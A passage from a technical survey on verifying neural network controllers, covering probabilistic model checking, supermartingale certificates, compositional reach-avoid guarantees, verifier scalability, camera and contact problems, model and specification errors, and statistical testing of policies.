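When the tail cannot be cut off, one can compute the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) does this for controllers with faulty actuators, which carry out each action twice with probability 0.2. The method groups states into boxes in which the network chooses the same action, then computes which boxes can follow and with what probability. The result is a Markov decision process, a finite model that combines random outcomes with unknown choices, which here are the system's exact position within each box. A model checker computes the probability of failure under the worst choice at each step, which gives an upper limit on the actual probability.

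This worked for up to seven steps on a pendulum and a cart-pole, each with a controller of three layers of 64 neurons. At seven steps, the pendulum model had about 160,000 boxes and took about 50 minutes. The computed probability of failure was exactly zero for part of the starting region.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned to policies that choose their actions at random. Such a policy might brake with probability 0.6 in one corner of a box and 0.8 in another, so the model has to store a range of probabilities for each action. Their program splits boxes until these ranges are narrow enough. A selection of results:

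| Task | Steps | Shape of the sets | Proven limit on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, large starting set | 20 | rectangles | 63% | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, large starting set | 20 | octagons | 0% | 33 min |
| Cruise control, coarse splitting | 7 | octagons | 12% | 52 min |
| Cruise control, finer splitting | 7 | octagons | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 5.7% | 71 min |

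The two results for the bouncing ball concern the same policy, so the figure of 63% comes entirely from the approximation. The horizons were typically the longest that Bacci and Parker could check in three hours. If the cruise control acts ten times a second, as it did in the 2021 study by Bacci and colleagues, seven steps are 0.7 seconds of driving. In that study, Bacci and colleagues proved that most of their non-random policies for this task were safe for unlimited time when the sensors were exact.

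More computing power would not extend these results to unlimited time, because the policies choose actions at random. They use the softmax function to turn the network's outputs into probabilities, and softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Even a well-trained cruise control therefore has some chance of accelerating at every step. As long as the gap and the speed stay within fixed limits, it will eventually accelerate enough times in a row to cause a crash. A user who wants permanent safety can avoid this problem by having the controller always take the most probable action after training, and verifying that policy instead.

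### Certificates that fall on average

Certificate functions can limit the probability of failure without following the system step by step. For a random system, the function V does not have to fall at every step. It only has to avoid rising on average:

expected value of V(x′) ≤ V(x), with V ≥ 0 everywhere

A quantity with this property is called a supermartingale. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example, provided that the gambler cannot go into debt. A gambler who starts with 1 coin has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever holding 20, because otherwise the average would exceed 1 coin. The general rule is

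P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(x₀)/λ

To see why, stop the process as soon as V reaches λ, or after t steps if it has not done so. The average of V when the process stops is at most V(x₀). The runs that reached λ contribute at least λ times their probability to this average, and the others contribute at least zero. So λ times the probability of reaching λ is at most V(x₀). The bound does not depend on t, so it holds for unlimited time. If V is at most 1 in every starting state and at least 20 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever failing is at most 5%.

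The running example shows when this is possible. Suppose the noise is proportional to the state, as when an actuator is off by a random percentage, so that x′ = (0.2 + w)x, where w follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. On average, |x| shrinks to at most 54% of its value in one step, so V(x) = 20|x| is a supermartingale. From a start with |x| ≤ 0.05, the probability of ever leaving [−1, 1] is at most 5%. The noise has no upper limit, but both the noise and the risk shrink as the state approaches zero. In the earlier example, the noise does not shrink with the state and failure is certain, so no certificate can prove a probability of failure below 100%.

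A reach-avoid task does not have this problem because it ends. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a certificate for such tasks, the reach-avoid supermartingale. It is a nonnegative function V of the system's state that is at most 1 at the start and at least λ in unsafe states. Outside the goal, wherever V is at most λ, it falls on average by at least a fixed ε > 0 per step. V cannot fall forever without becoming negative, so the system must eventually reach either the goal or the level λ, and the probability of reaching λ first is at most 1/λ. The guarantee sets no deadline for reaching the goal. The certificate is a neural network, and the method can verify an existing policy, adjust one that fails verification or train a new one.

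### Multiplying the probabilities of subtasks

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) combines these certificates. The method represents the task as a graph of reach-avoid subtasks, trains a policy and a certificate for each edge, and multiplies the proven probabilities along a path.

Because the subtasks' success probabilities are multiplied, each one must be proved to be high, so they also improved the bound. They require V to fall on average to a fraction γ of its value at each step, rather than by a fixed amount. If the system needs at least N steps to get from a starting state to an unsafe one, the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ. This follows from applying the gambler's rule to V(x(t))/γᵗ, which also does not rise on average and is at least λ/γᴺ by the time the system becomes unsafe. In their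 example, with γ = 0.99, a certificate with λ = 100 proves a success probability of 99.87%, compared with 99% under the old bound. Proving 99.9% takes a λ of about 100 instead of 1,000, which makes the certificate much easier to learn.

They tested the method on the nine rooms that Wang and Zhu later adapted, with the same kind of random disturbance. The point had to travel from one corner room to the opposite one. A policy trained on the whole task sometimes hit a wall, and the 2022 method could not prove any probability of success for it. With the task divided into moves between rooms and a limit of four hours per move, Žikelić and colleagues verified nine moves, with proven probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%. The best complete route consists of three:

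| Move | Proven probability of success |
|---|---|
| Start to the room above | 72.3% |
| Across to the far side | 61.5% |
| Up to the goal | 74.5% |
| Whole route | 33.0% |

The simplest route, through the other corner, contained a move that they could not verify.

A guarantee of 33% is low, but it is a lower bound, and none of the plotted trajectories for the three policies touched a wall. If a robot had to complete five such routes in a row, the guarantee would fall to 0.4%. The method does not cover endless tasks, because the graph cannot contain cycles.

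VEL-∞ proves that a policy is certain to circle through similar rooms forever. The disturbance is random but has a fixed maximum, and if a policy can withstand that maximum, the disturbance's probabilities do not matter. The comparison with Žikelić and colleagues' work is not quite fair, because they verified neural networks, while Wang and Zhu verified linear policies. It still suggests trying a worst-case proof first whenever disturbances are bounded and small. Probabilistic certificates are more useful for disturbances that no policy can withstand in the worst case.

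Proven probabilities have also risen. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) sets a 95% threshold for the proven probability of success on reach-avoid tasks with random noise in continuous time, and meets it in every case study. In one, a neural controller takes a three-variable model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft from near-hover to forward flight. The task in each case study is a single manoeuvre.

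### Estimated probabilities

Proofs of this kind need equations for the environment. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) avoid this requirement in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* by estimating each subtask's probability of success from simulated runs. Each subtask has a time limit, and its exit conditions fit the entry conditions of the next, like the pre- and post-regions of the racing car.

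The user states the required probability for the whole task, such as 95% for crossing a labyrinth without touching lava. A planning program then calculates the success probability that each subtask needs. If the route has five subtasks, each needs about 99%. If one of them reaches only 97% after training, the other four need about 99.5%, or the program looks for a route that avoids that subtask. The method therefore trains policies only for subtasks that the plan needs. It also worked with policies that receive only camera images as input, for which none of the proof methods described so far has an exact model.

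Neary and colleagues prove that if every subtask meets its requirement, so does the whole task. Whether a subtask meets its requirement is estimated from test runs. Showing with 95% confidence that a subtask succeeds at least 99% of the time takes 299 runs without a failure. The requirement applies to every entry state, but the runs start from only a sample of them, so they could miss a small group of entry states that violate the requirement. The preceding subtask might leave the system in exactly those states.

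### Repeating a task with probability one

Randomness is less of a threat to liveness than to safety, because a robot that misses its charging station can try again, while a crash is final. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.7, and a failed attempt leaves the robot safe, the probability of ten misses in a row is at most about six in a million. With probability one, the robot eventually reaches the station, and does so again each time it leaves.

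A supermartingale can prove that the robot keeps returning to the charging station. Let B be the set of states at the station, and let W be a function that is never negative. The expected value of W must fall by at least ε per step outside B, but W may jump to any value inside B. Because W cannot fall below zero, its expected value cannot keep falling, so the robot reaches B with probability one. The same argument applies after each visit. The safety half of the task still requires a proof that the robot stays inside an invariant with probability one.

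Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, found that reinforcement learning can supply such a function. Many training algorithms estimate a value function, the expected discounted reward from each state. Suppose that the reward is 1 at every step in B and 0 elsewhere. States from which the robot will soon reach B then have a high value, and on the way there the value rises on average. It can never exceed 1/(1−γ), where γ is now the discount factor. Abate and colleagues prove that

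W(x) = 1/(1−γ) − value of x

is a valid certificate, provided that the policy reaches B with probability one and the expected number of steps to get there has an upper limit H. Their theorem also covers more general conditions, such as "if requests keep arriving, deliveries keep happening", and applies to any property that temporal logic can express.

The guaranteed decrease per step is ε = (1−γ)·γᴴ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.0037 for H = 100 but only about 0.0000004 for H = 1,000. Discounting therefore leaves a verifier very little margin on long trips.

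Three other papers from 2026 extend the theory. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* concerns the same broad class of properties, *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* concerns models with parameters, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* concerns monitoring certificates while the system runs.

Abate and colleagues tested their result on finite grid worlds, where solving a system of linear equations gives the exact value function. On a continuous system, a neural network would learn only an approximation. That approximation would count as a proof only if it passed a verifier's check at every state.

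## What limits these methods on complex tasks

The table compares the main proofs about neural network controllers. The fifth column lists what people had to choose before the computation could begin, besides the environment model and the definition of safety.

| System | State variables | Networks | Horizon | Chosen by people | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a rectangle (Zhou and Tripakis) | 2 | 2 × 1024 | unlimited | candidate invariant | 5 s |
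| Cruise control (Teuber and colleagues) | 2 | 4 × 64 | unlimited | control envelope and its proof | 124 s |
| Cart-pole (Bacci and colleagues) | 4 | 2 × 64 | unlimited | directions of the polyhedra | 174 s |
| Spacecraft docking (Mandal and colleagues) | 4 | five of 2 × 20 | until docking | sequence of starting squares | 5.7 h |
| Racing car with lasers (Ivanov and colleagues) | 4 | two of 2 × 64, six smaller ones | unlimited | segment types, rewards, recurrent set | 36,500 instance-hours |
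| Quadrotor following a path (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | 2 × 32 | while it stays in the certified region | size of the region | 644 s |
| Quadrotor reaching an altitude (Sasaki and colleagues) | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 steps | settings of the tool | 33 s |

The last two rows, both from 2026, have the largest state spaces, and neither is an unconditional proof for unlimited time. In the table, the proofs without a time limit cover at most four state variables, although Shi and colleagues' Lyapunov proof for a planar quadrotor has six. In the twelve-variable result, Sasaki and colleagues let the quadrotor's starting position and velocity vary, but fix its three starting angles and three starting rotation rates at zero. The property concerns only the altitude, which has to settle between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds.

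### How large a network verifiers accept

The size of the controller explains only part of this pattern. In the racing car proof, the neural networks accounted for about 5% of the computing time. Verifiers that examine a network on its own also accept far larger ones than any in the table. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools and 3,618 queries about 553 networks. α,β-CROWN came first. Second place went to vibecheck, which Bak and a colleague produced in two months with a language model writing the code. The competition's networks vary enormously in size:

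| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov certificate for a controller | 275 | 6 |
| Other certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Generator of camera images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

These sizes cover all the problems posed, whether or not a tool solved them. Queries about image classifiers typically ask whether the answer stays the same when one particular image changes slightly. Within such small changes, the input to most ReLUs keeps the same sign, so even a huge network behaves almost like a linear function. A certificate with a few hundred parameters is a serious test problem because it has to satisfy its inequalities over the machine's whole operating region, where many more ReLUs can switch on or off.

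The competition has also begun to accept the kinds of problems that arise in closed loops. Its old file format could not describe multiple calls to the same network, which are needed for k-induction. The 2026 version can, and it also allows nonlinear conditions. One of the new problem sets is about adaptive cruise control.

### Every state variable multiplies the work

A grid with ten cells per axis has 10⁴ cells for a docking spacecraft with four state variables and 10¹² for a quadrotor with twelve. The slowest check by Vertovec and colleagues processed about 1,400 regions per second. At that rate, the spacecraft's grid would take about seven seconds and the quadrotor's more than 22 years. A graphics card a hundred times as fast would finish the quadrotor's grid in about twelve weeks, but adding two state variables would bring the time back to more than 22 years.

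Practical verifiers split a region only where their bounds are too loose. Vertovec and colleagues found that most splitting happens where the barrier function or its safety condition is close to zero. The number of regions depended much more on the system than on the network. A barrier function with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons needed 9,142 regions, while four barrier functions with two layers of 64 neurons needed between 1,432 and three million. Adaptive splitting does not remove the exponential growth with dimension, because the states where a condition equals zero usually form a surface with only one dimension fewer than the state space. At ten cells per dimension, covering that surface takes roughly 10³ cells for a four-dimensional state space and 10¹¹ for a twelve-dimensional one.

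Some methods avoid the grid but have other limits. A forward computation can follow one large enclosure instead of many small cells, as CORA did for the quadrotor, but its error can grow with every step. Shen and Chou reached 72 dimensions only with nearly linear polynomials and short horizons, and Xiong and Jagannathan reached 896 variables only with linear dynamics. Harapanahalli and colleagues' matrix check needs 2ⁿ cases for each part of the region instead of 10ⁿ, but this still grows exponentially with n. With a control envelope, the network verifier doesn't have to include the physics in its search, but someone has to find the envelope first.

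General-purpose solvers, which also work without a grid, search through the logical cases of a formula or solve an optimisation problem. Li and colleagues explain that these methods usually scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. Some also require a special structure, such as polynomial dynamics or fairly shallow ReLU networks.

### Cameras

The racing car proof relied on a formula for every laser reading. Nobody can write such a formula for a camera image, because its pixels depend on the light, the weather and everything else in view. Allowing each pixel to take any value does not work either. Even a 64 by 64 greyscale image has 4,096 pixels, and nearly all combinations of their values are random noise that no camera would record. A controller may well act dangerously on such noise, and the proof would then fail because of images that never occur.

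A generative model can stand in for the camera. In one problem set that Ladner and colleagues describe, a network draws a road scene from the distance to a vehicle and a few random numbers that vary the scene, and a second network processes the image. The verifier treats the two networks as one function, so it searches over five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. If the second network were a controller connected in a loop with the vehicle's dynamics, the methods for low-dimensional states would apply in principle.

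Such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce images of low sun on a wet road, the proof does not apply to those conditions. Reflective surfaces caused the same problem for the racing car's much simpler sensor.

Another approach leaves the image out of the proof and relies on a perception contract, which is an assumption about how wrong the vision system's output can be, for example that its distance estimate is always within half a metre of the true distance. The proof then has to cover every estimate the contract allows, which can make safety much harder to prove. In Bacci and colleagues' cruise control task, most of the proofs failed once they had to allow for a small measurement error. There must also be evidence that the contract holds. For a real camera, this usually comes from tests on recorded images, which cannot show that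 it holds for every image.

### Contact and long manipulation tasks

A robot that clears a table grips, pushes and puts down objects, and the equations of motion change whenever it touches something. Each contact point can be open, sticking or sliding, so a grip with four contact points has 81 combinations. A verifier must follow every combination that its current enclosure allows, much as the racing car's verifier had to follow every wall that a laser might hit. Contact also magnifies small errors. If a surface has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, an uncertainty of 0.1 millimetres in position becomes an uncertainty of 10 newtons in force.

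The boundaries between subtasks are just as hard to write down. Four numbers describe how the racing car enters a corner, but a post-region for "the cup is in the hand" would have to include how the cup sits between the fingers, how firmly they press and how full the cup is. A grip that is good enough for lifting may be wrong for pouring, and the mistake becomes visible only when the robot tilts the cup.

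Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, review research on such tasks and identify hidden preconditions of this kind as a source of danger. An early error can have no apparent effect for several steps and then cause harm during a later contact. They compare manipulation with navigation and walking, and find that only manipulation regularly combines five difficulties: long horizons, instructions in everyday language, physical contact, unsafe behaviour in runs that count as successful, and interactions between planning and execution. They conclude that formal support for long tasks with a lot of contact is weak, and they warn against treating a high success rate as evidence of safety.

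### Other agents

Each additional car adds at least a position and a speed to the state, and the proof must also assume something about what that car's driver will do. If other drivers could do anything, no policy would be safe, because another car could always ram the controlled one. Most of the proofs therefore restrict what other agents can do. The lead car in Bacci and colleagues' task never changes speed, and Teuber and colleagues' positive results for collision avoidance hold only for an intruder in level flight.

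A person who follows a system's advice adds another agent to the verification problem. In the competition version of VerticalCAS, pilots can respond to many of the advisories with any of three accelerations, so ten steps allow up to 59,049 sequences of responses. For tools that cannot analyze all of these efficiently, Sasaki and colleagues permit two simplifications: the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. CORA proved safety for two of the four initial rates of descent under the first simplification but only one under the second, and found violations in all the other cases. Neither simplification covers every possible sequence of responses, because the acceleration that looks most dangerous at each step is not necessarily the worst choice over ten steps.

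### When the model is wrong

A controller proved stable for a model can still fail on the real system. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) flew a small quadrotor with a linear controller that they had proved stable for a simplified linear model. The controller was slow in still air and failed when a powerful fan blew at the quadrotor. They attribute this mainly to the difference between the model and the real aircraft.

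A proof can tolerate a model error if the error has a known limit. Li and colleagues give a condition that a network verifier can check. Suppose a function V falls by a fraction κ at each step, except that the model error can add up to ν:

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ν

If V(x) is at most ρ, then V(x′) is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν. This is at most ρ if ν ≤ κρ, so the set where V ≤ ρ remains invariant. In the running example, V(x) = |x|, κ = 0.8 and ρ = 1, so the proof tolerates an error of up to 0.8 per step. If the real machine multiplied its state by 1.5 instead of 1.2 before the action, the model would be wrong by at most 0.3 inside [−1, 1], and the system would still be safe.

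The verifier has to search over possible errors as well as states, so each independent source of error adds a dimension to the search. Engineers also have to establish the error limit ν. They can measure the error in many situations, but they cannot prove from measurements that it never exceeds ν. Some proofs also tolerate only small errors, as the racing car's narrow pre-region shows.

The model also includes the timing of the controller's actions. The controllers in the annual tool comparison act at fixed intervals, but immrax, one of the four tools, can only analyse a controller that acts continuously, so its proofs apply to a slightly different system. Modelling the timing exactly can take a lot of computation, as it did for the racing car.

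Verification methods mostly assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its numbers. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits. As Ladner and colleagues point out, one tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to obey the limits exactly. If its output misses the required condition by up to 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the counterexample cannot overrule another tool's proof.

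### When the property is wrong

A correct proof of the wrong statement can be hard to notice. For example, Amir and colleagues used whiRL 2.0 and reported that Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate if network conditions stay poor. In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) rechecked four whiRL properties of Aurora with their own tool, Reinfier. They agreed with whiRL on three but found a counterexample to this one, because the whiRL team had made a mistake when translating the property into constraints for the verifier. The whiRL team confirmed the mistake.

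The intended property is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate whenever it sends at least twice as many packets as arrive and delays stay close to the minimum. Yang and colleagues searched for the ratio at which this becomes true, and found that Aurora is certain to lower its rate eventually only if it sends about 50 packets for every one that arrives. The verifier had worked correctly, and a longer run or a faster computer would not have exposed the error.

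To make such mistakes less likely, Yang and colleagues designed a short, readable language for properties. Their tool can also check the same property with several verifiers. This protects against a fault in one verifier, but not against a mistake in the property, because they all check the same one. Trying to refute a property in simulation, or varying its limits as Yang and colleagues did, is a better test of whether it means what its author intended.

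### Who divides the task

For every unlimited-time proof in the table, a person supplied the idea that made the induction work: a rectangle, a set of directions, an envelope or a list of track segments. Algorithms now make some of the remaining choices, such as the racing car's pre-regions and the coordinates in which Song and colleagues' boxes are closed. Language models can supply the idea itself, as when GPT-5 found control envelopes for most of Kabra and colleagues' test problems.

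Asking a language model to propose an invariant carries little risk, because a checker will reject a bad one. Asking it for subtasks or safety properties is riskier. If the model omits a forbidden region from the property, a valid proof can still allow the robot to enter that region. Kim and colleagues list omitted constraints, misunderstood goals, and incorrect assumptions about what an object can do among the errors that robots make when they turn an instruction into a plan. Proving the resulting subtasks separately would not reveal such errors, because the proofs assume the plan is correct.

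### Testing instead of proving

Statistical verification uses random simulations instead of a proof. For example, if 459 independent runs are all safe, we can conclude with 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of the situations the simulator draws. The required number of runs is the same for four state variables as for 896. The method also doesn't need explicit equations for a camera or a grip, as long as a simulator can reproduce their behavior.

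Curcio and colleagues build this test into training. They begin with a region of starting states in which a linear controller is provably stable for their simplified model. They train a neural network on starting states from this region and test it on new random ones. They add any failures to the training data and test again. When the network passes, they enlarge the region along one axis and repeat, until the region cannot grow along any axis.

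They compared the result with four policies from a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, SAC, and some of its safety-oriented variants. The table gives the estimated percentage of unsafe runs from the original region and from the enlarged one:

| Training method | Cart-pole, original | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, original | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curcio and colleagues' method | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
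| SAC | 13.7 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| SAC with rewards for stability | 2.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 15.0 |
| SAC with penalties for violations | 2.6 | 7.1 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| SAC added to the linear controller | 5.0 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 40.7 |

The four SAC policies ended training with similar rewards, so reward was again a poor indicator of safety. The enlarged region was 6 times the original volume for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. Both regions grew by about 57% per axis on average, and the volume ratios differ because the quadrotor has more dimensions. The quadrotor took 14 hours on 1,000 processor cores, or 32 hours for a version trained with noise in its observations and actions. The 32-hour figure is comparable to the computation used for the racing car proof, although it includes training.

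One reason to accept such evidence is that none of the unlimited-time proofs in the table covers a quadrotor with twelve state variables and direct control of its four rotors. More runs also strengthen the guarantee, and about 4.6 million safe runs would reduce the limit on failures from 1% to one in a million. Curcio and colleagues defend their fixed horizon as standard practice in verifying aircraft and cars. On the real quadrotor, both of their networks completed the course in front of the fan, but the linear controller with its mathematical proof did not.

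The percentage measured in simulation is an average over the situations that the simulator draws, and the dangerous ones may be too rare to appear, like the dangerous sequences of gusts in Teuber and colleagues' airship tests. The percentage applies to one run of limited length, and even a small risk per run adds up over long operation. Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If 50 policies are each unsafe slightly more than 1% of the time, the probability that at least one passes the test by luck is about 39%. A procedure that keeps testing new policies until one passes therefore needs a stricter limit for each attempt.

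The simulator can also be wrong. Curcio and colleagues took the two quadrotor policies that had passed the test for the original, smaller region and flew them in a second, more realistic simulator. Neither completed the course, but the policies for the enlarged region did, so Curcio and colleagues suggest using the size of the tested region to judge whether a policy is ready for a real machine. A mathematical proof based on the first simulator's equations would not have predicted the failures either.
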